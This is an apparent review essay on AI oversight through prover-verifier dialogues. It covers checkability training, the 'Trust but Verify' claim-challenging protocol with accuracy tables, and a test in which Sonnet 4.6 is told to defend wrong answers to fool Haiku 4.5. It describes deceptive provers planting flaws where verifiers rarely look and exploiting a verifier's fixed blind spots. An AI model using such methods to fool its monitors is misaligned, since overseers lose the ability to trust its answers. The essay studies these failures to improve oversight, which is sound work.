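The experiment is a mild test of deception because GPT-4o-mini wrote the bugs, and the prompt for GPT-4o, the stronger model defending the programs, did not reveal whether a program contained one. GPT-4o may often have defended a broken program that it had misjudged as correct. The sneaky prover in checkability training, by contrast, writes the flaw and the surrounding argument together and learns which combinations succeed. A stronger model that planted its own bugs could put them where the verifier rarely checks and prepare an answer to the obvious question.

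The verifier also started from the same model that wrote the bugs. This could help it detect the kinds of change that model tends to make, or cause it to miss the same details when reading as when writing.

A prepared deceiver would have no trouble answering the questions in the printed nip exchanges. After training, one verifier asks how a program handles negative numbers and one-element lists. The prover replies that the program tries every possibility and includes the single element, and the verifier accepts. The verifier cannot run the program, so it has to check this description by reading the code. In the graph task, by contrast, the verifier could check a wrong reply for itself.

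The experiment used only one pair of models, so it can't show how the benefit of questioning changes with the capability gap. Hammond and Adam-Day say in their 2025 conference slides that they still plan to test the effects of scale, and that training algorithms need much more progress.

### Questioning an answer claim by claim

*Trust but Verify*, published in May 2026, uses models without further training and gives their dialogue a fixed structure. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five separate claims and a short explanation. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim it finds weakest. If challenged, the prover defends that claim and may change its answer. If the verifier has not reached a verdict after 12 rounds, the answer counts as rejected.

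The researchers focus on answers that the verifier accepts and the prover has never changed. A user would rely on these answers and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. The method assumes an honest prover that defends the answer it rates highest.

In one printed dialogue, the question is how to design a quick test for a retrovirus, whose genes are made of RNA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the prover, correctly chooses the option that copies the RNA into DNA before sequencing it, and claims that this step is necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, objects that modern machines can read RNA directly. Sonnet then claims only that copying is the standard validated practice, and Haiku accepts. The objection exposes a real overstatement, but Haiku has no way to look up the standard practice, so it accepts the reply based on its existing knowledge and how plausible the reply sounds.

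The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The last two columns show how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. These figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who also wrote *Trust but Verify* and returned to its data in September 2026.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Accuracy of answers accepted unchanged | Accuracy of the rest | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
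|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
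| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

*Trust but Verify* reports two sets of figures for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond. In its main results, 77% of questions were accepted, and the accepted answers were 84.2% accurate. Its appendix and the September paper both use the figures in the table, where the share accepted is lower, at 54.5%, and accuracy is higher. In both versions, accepted answers were far more accurate than the rest.

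High accuracy among accepted answers is not enough to show that the verifier is useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first answers were wrong on only eight of the GPQA questions, so almost any selection of them would have had high accuracy. Most of the answers Flash-Lite rejected were correct.

### When accepted answers are no better

Sonnet and Haiku produced both the largest difference in the table and the only negative one. On GPQA Diamond, accepted answers were 42 percentage points more accurate than the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, they were 7 points less accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from −13.9 to +0.1, so Haiku's acceptance there was useless as a sign of a right answer and possibly misleading. Both tests used the same two models, so the gap in their general ability cannot explain the change. The questions on Humanity's Last Exam were harder, and Haiku presumably knew too little to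 judge the answers.

*Trust but Verify* suggests how this could reverse the signal. A verifier may challenge claims it partly recognises and accept claims it can't assess. If it knows slightly more about the easier questions, it will challenge more of the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues offer this only as one possible explanation, and testing it would require a record of what Haiku challenged and why.

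GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on the same questions, although Gemini still accepted more than a third of the wrong first answers. The answers they accepted were 49 points more accurate than the rest in mathematics but 24 points less accurate in engineering, though engineering had only 25 questions.

*Trust but Verify* also tested a stronger verifier, GPT-5.5-pro instead of Flash-Lite, with the same prover, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of the prover's GPQA answers accepted unchanged rose from 57% to 75%, and the accuracy of those answers stayed at 97.3%. The paper attributes the improvement to longer questioning, which averaged 14.3 rounds instead of 1.9. But this version also gave the prover up to six attempts at each question, and the extra attempts may account for some or all of the improvement. The 14.3-round average must combine rounds from several attempts, because each attempt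 was limited to 12.

When the prover is honest, sampling it repeatedly gives much of the same information without a verifier. When Sonnet 4.6 answered each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. The two methods catch different mistakes, though, and Haiku rejected 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which a set of eight samples agreed. Agreement would be worthless against a deceptive prover, which could give the same wrong answer every time.

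### Provers told to defend a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues added the deceptive prover that the May paper left out. Their test produced the two fool rates mentioned at the outset. They told Sonnet 4.6 the right answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions and instructed it to defend a wrong one. They did not tell Haiku 4.5 about this, and it followed its usual instructions, with up to 12 rounds of questioning. In the "naive" version, Sonnet argued for a plausible wrong option. In the "strategic" version, they also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model.

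| Prover's instructions | Wrong answers accepted | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 12 of 198 | 6.1% |
| Strategic | 18 of 198 | 9.1% |

Four runs ended because the prover's replies were in an unusable format. The researchers counted these runs as rejections, but leaving them out hardly changes the rates.

The difference between the two versions may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues used an exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions where the two versions had different outcomes. It gave p = 0.307, meaning that if the instructions made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 31% of the time. The test is too small to detect a modest effect, so this result does not show that the strategic instructions were useless.

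The p-value also shows how much the failures overlapped. With totals of 12 and 18, the usual two-sided form of the test gives 0.307 only if Haiku was fooled on 9 questions in the naive version alone, 15 in the strategic version alone, and 3 in both. Haiku accepted a wrong answer in at least one version on 27 of the 198 questions, or 13.6%, so a prover that could try both approaches would have fooled it considerably more often than either fool rate suggests.

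Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right answers in the ordinary runs, so it was not simply rejecting everything. It also accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, a higher rate than for wrong answers in either deceptive version. Honest mistakes probably occur on questions that both models find hard, whereas the deceptive prover also had to defend wrong answers to easy ones. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar with their consultants, but the 47 honest mistakes here are too few to establish the difference.

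### Why these rates do not limit a trained deceiver

Soundness depends on the most successful strategy available to the prover. Each fool rate measures one strategy, so it gives only an approximate lower bound on how often the best strategy succeeds. Running the same two prompts on more questions would measure their success more precisely, but it would not show whether a different prompt would fool the verifier more often.

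Training could raise the fool rate a great deal even without teaching the prover any new kind of argument. Suppose that one way of arguing fools the verifier 30% of the time and all others fail. A prompted prover that uses it in one case out of five has a fool rate of 6%. Reinforcement learning would reward the cases where it worked, and a prover that learned to argue this way every time would reach 30%. It could then find better arguments. Sonnet could do neither, because it had no feedback from earlier dialogues.

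Training could also improve the verifier, so the 2026 figures are not a lower limit for a trained game either.

### When repeated questions reduce the error

*Trust but Verify* takes the idea of questioning the prover from classical interactive proofs. If a false claim survives each round with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on overseeing AI with interactive proofs, relies on the same principle, and the work grows only linearly with the number of repetitions.

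The rounds do not have to be fully independent. The probability of surviving all of them is

P(pass round 1) × P(pass round 2, having passed 1) × … × P(pass round T, having passed all the others).

If every factor is at most q, the product is at most q^T. The limit therefore has to hold in each round regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, including anything the prover learned from the questions. Zhang and colleagues base their theorem on this condition and allow the limit to differ from round to round.

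Some mathematical checks meet it. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying two tables of numbers (matrices) A and B gives C. The verifier picks a random list t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If the claim is false, AB and C differ in at least one entry. With the rest of t fixed, changing the number that multiplies this entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Bt) and Ct, so they can agree for at most one of the two values. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. The verifier draws a new t each round, so this limit holds every time, however clever the prover is.

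### A fixed blind spot

A language model's questions have no such limit. The verifier may be unable to detect certain flaws, however often it asks. Suppose it can never detect the flaw in 10% of false claims and has a 50% chance per round of detecting the flaw in each of the others. In the first round, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of false claims survive, so measuring only that round would give q = 0.55. After T rounds, the true share that survives is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^T.

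| Rounds | Survival predicted by q^T | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| 12 | 0.08% | 10.0% |

By round 12, the prediction is too low by a factor of about 130. The verifier catches the easy claims early, so those that remain are mostly ones it cannot catch. The chance of surviving the next round therefore rises towards 1, which breaks the condition on the factors. Asking more questions can't reduce the error below 10%. A prover that learns where the blind spot is can choose all its false claims from there and survive every time.

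In the code experiment, the trained solo verifier was usually right all ten times or wrong all ten times about a given program, so asking it again would have achieved little. Training did not push the results to these extremes with most of the interactive protocols, which leaves more room for repetition to help. However, Hammond and Adam-Day measured repeated runs with the same provers, which had no chance to adapt to the verifier's remaining weaknesses.

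The questions also have to be hard to predict. *iSMC* (2026), a paper on certifying the results of software-checking tools, notes that interaction adds power in classical proofs only if the verifier acts randomly. If a prover can work out every question in advance, it can put all its answers in one message, and the dialogue adds nothing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but a prover can still predict the model's questions if they nearly always challenge the same sort of claim.

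Another problem with applying q^T to the dialogues in *Trust but Verify* is that Haiku could accept in any round, even the first, so the prover didn't have to pass 12 tests. Each of the up to 12 rounds was another chance for Haiku to be fooled, as when an attacker submits many wrong solutions. If the chance of being fooled is 5% in each round, the chance of accepting a false answer within 12 rounds is about 46%, so more questions make the verifier easier to fool.

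Zhang and colleagues avoid this by counting only checks with a known chance of exposing an error. In their main example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with fixed records. A faulty schedule breaks at least one requirement, so a correctly performed check exposes it with probability at least 1/100, whatever the prover replies.

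This gives a guarantee, but it takes many checks. If the organiser performs each check correctly at least 90% of the time, the chance of exposing a faulty schedule is at least 0.9% per round. Reducing the risk of accepting one to 5% then takes 332 passed checks, since 0.991^332 is just under 0.05. Going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker. Every extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a good schedule by mistake. If every mistake led to a rejection, an organiser who made one in every ten checks would almost always reject a good schedule before completing all 332.
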